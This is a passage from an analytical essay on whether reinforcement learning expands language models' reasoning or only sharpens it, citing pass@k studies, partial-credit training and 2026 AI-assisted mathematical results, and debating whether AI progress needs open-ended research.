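If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems it can't yet solve.

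Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An invented test with two problems shows why k matters:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
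|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems from its training set.

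| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On the 2024 AIME questions, the base model solved 23 of 30 at least once, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning sharpens what the base model already does. They suggest that answers unlike anything the base model would normally write earn no reward because they are nearly always nonsense. Training on a stronger model's written solutions raised the success rate for any number of attempts, but the new ideas came from the stronger model.

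One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also requires the reasoning to be correct, and finds that training then helps at every k. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on a school mathematics test, and found sound reasoning for 24. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test.

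A better reply is that the training was too short or used the wrong rewards. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that ProRL, a method by Liu and colleagues, extended what models could do on puzzles that the base models handled poorly. Sun and colleagues' own experiment is a cleaner test because they turned an old Flash game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so no model could have seen solutions in training. On one family of puzzles, the base model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle.

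When Sun and colleagues rewarded the model only for complete solutions, it learned nothing. Rewarding it for each test case passed helped at first, but the model still almost never produced a complete solution. They then gave partial credit for about 100 steps before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved all the puzzles in the test set.

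That test set had 100 puzzles, so the base model had failed all of its roughly 12,800 attempts. Its average chance of success was therefore probably below about 0.02% per attempt, and the word "sharpening" doesn't fit this result well. The experiment resembles Lenski's, in which EQU evolved only when simpler functions also earned energy. In both experiments, the designers supplied the stepping stones through a graded reward and did not reward novelty.

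Other studies found ways to train models that had few or no early successes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used partial credit to teach a behaviour that the base model produced about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success had failed to teach it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that practice on easier tasks can help models with harder ones. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But they also gave the models a few worked solutions from a teacher, so the improvement didn't come from exploration alone.

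The latest findings are still mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, but that is a difference of one problem out of 30. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, saw pass@256 rise from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128. They still favour sharpening, because the small model's internal signals of arithmetic mistakes barely changed during training. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and grew later.

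In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer the most helpful explanation. They studied agents that take many steps and see the result of each. The trained model outperformed the base model however many attempts both had. Yet when both models faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better next step less than half the time. It did better mainly after mistakes and late in a task. The base model would plausibly have taken most of the trained model's individual steps, but was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence.

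The distinction between sharpening what a model can already do and discovering new solutions largely disappears over long tasks. If a task takes 50 correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Training has only sharpened each step, but the base model would never have produced the complete solution in practice.

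The evidence suggests that pass-or-fail rewards on short problems mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while partial credit and longer tasks let it reach new ones. These experiments used fairly small open models. Leading companies train much larger models for longer, so the results may understate what reinforcement learning can do.

### Four mathematical results from 2026

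The most impressive results in AI so far came from models that researchers pointed at famous problems.

| Problem | Posed in | Result in 2026 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True | Proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | False in three or more dimensions | Short direct calculation |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | False | Nine outside mathematicians |
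| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | Exactly 9/4 | New proofs of the faster method by outsiders, and Lean for the exponent |

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

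The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials, such as the one that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). It says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial function undoes the first, as (x − y², y) does in this example. A function with a nonzero constant determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output would refute the conjecture. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), notes that the counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

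The work needed to multiply two matrices grows as a power of their size, and the question was how low the exponent could go. Earlier methods had brought it down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), OpenAI's AI found a method with exponent 9/4 and then proved that no method can do better.

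The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, involved the closest documented cooperation between a person and a model. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

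These results are a serious problem for the advice that people must abandon the highest goals to reach them. Stanley and Lehman could say that the goals had become achievable by 2026, as they could about the Moon landing, but mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

The deception argument itself holds up better. It applies only when a score that measures closeness to the goal leads the search astray. A proof checker accepts or rejects a complete proof, so it can't mislead a search in this way, but it can't guide one either. A language model can provide that guidance using mathematics learned in training. It can propose an intermediate result because the theorem would follow from it, even if the two look nothing alike. Random mutation of a maze robot's network can't do that. The deception argument therefore seems sound for searches that rely on a crude measure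 of progress, but wrong as a general rule for searches that involve planning.

Describing these problems as "targets" also obscures some of the exploration involved, because people had fixed the questions but not the answers. In the two disproofs, the successful search went against the conjecture as its author had stated it, and the exponent of matrix multiplication was not the one many experts expected. A program rewarded only for progress towards a proof of the Jacobian conjecture would have been seeking a proof that does not exist.

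People had also chosen questions whose answers could be checked. Cao and Yang observe that AI has made discoveries fastest where checking is easy and automatic, so these results are weak evidence about fields where the verifier gap is wide. The four successes alone also can't show how often the approach works, because that would require counting the famous problems the same models failed to solve.

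The results are harder to interpret for the claim about requirements. The models surpassed every mathematician on these problems after training on fixed objectives. Hughes and colleagues could still call them open-ended, as they do AlphaGo, if people can learn from what the models produce. Nobody can read 17 million lines of proof, but a 76,000-line version appeared within five days, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). However, counting these models as open-ended makes the claim compatible with fixed objectives, which removes most of its force as an argument for training AI differently.

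### Stepping stones built for other purposes

Defenders of the claim about research can instead follow the argument of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, accepting that the last steps toward large language models were planned but pointing out that the earlier ones served other purposes.

- *Graphics chips.* Manufacturers developed them for video games. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom.
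- *Next-word prediction.* In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text in order to measure how predictable English is. Engineers later used word prediction to help speech recognisers choose between phrases that sound alike.
- *The transformer.* Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation.
- *Proof libraries.* Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013, partly to verify software. Mathematicians then built its library, Mathlib, largely to check and share their own work.

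The transformer is the best example because its effect has been estimated. In Epoch AI's older study, its introduction was equivalent to almost two years of algorithmic progress, and it produced 72% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. The largest single algorithmic advance behind today's chatbots therefore came from a project with a narrower aim.

But that project did have an aim, and it measured progress with a fixed score for translation quality. Chip makers also had a target, faster graphics. This history is good evidence that nobody planned the whole route to modern AI, but poor evidence that people should work without objectives, since most of the stepping stones came from teams pursuing their own objectives. It supports funding many projects with different goals, much as Picbreeder benefited from visitors with different tastes.

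Deliberate work also mattered more once the main parts existed. Researchers who were trying to train language models more efficiently found the better balance between model size and data that supplied 16% of the gain. Developers raised computing power and improved their data for the same reason.

### What would count against this reply

As it stands, no evidence could refute the reply, because every invention uses something that somebody made for another purpose. A defender can therefore always trace a success back to an unplanned step. The Riemann proof depended on electricity, but that doesn't make the proof an argument against planning.

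The reply can be tested if it is a claim about how much unplanned steps contribute. Researchers could list the advances behind a given period of progress, estimate the size of each, and record what its inventors were trying to do at the time. For algorithms up to 2023, the transformer's 72% favours the defenders. If a similar accounting of later years found that nearly all the gains came from work aimed at better language models, that result would count against the defenders for that period.

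It also matters whether planned work would have produced the same step anyway. Google was using its own chips for neural networks by 2015, so without video games the field might have been delayed rather than blocked. But Google might not have built those chips if work on graphics cards hadn't already shown that large networks were worth running. Judging this requires estimating the length of the delay, and any estimate can be disputed.

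The best test may come from laboratories that automate their own research. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If systems aimed only at better scores invent a successor to the transformer, it will be hard to defend the claim that such advances must come from other kinds of research. If their progress stalls until somebody borrows an idea from an unrelated field, the claim's defenders will have predicted the result rather than explained it afterward.
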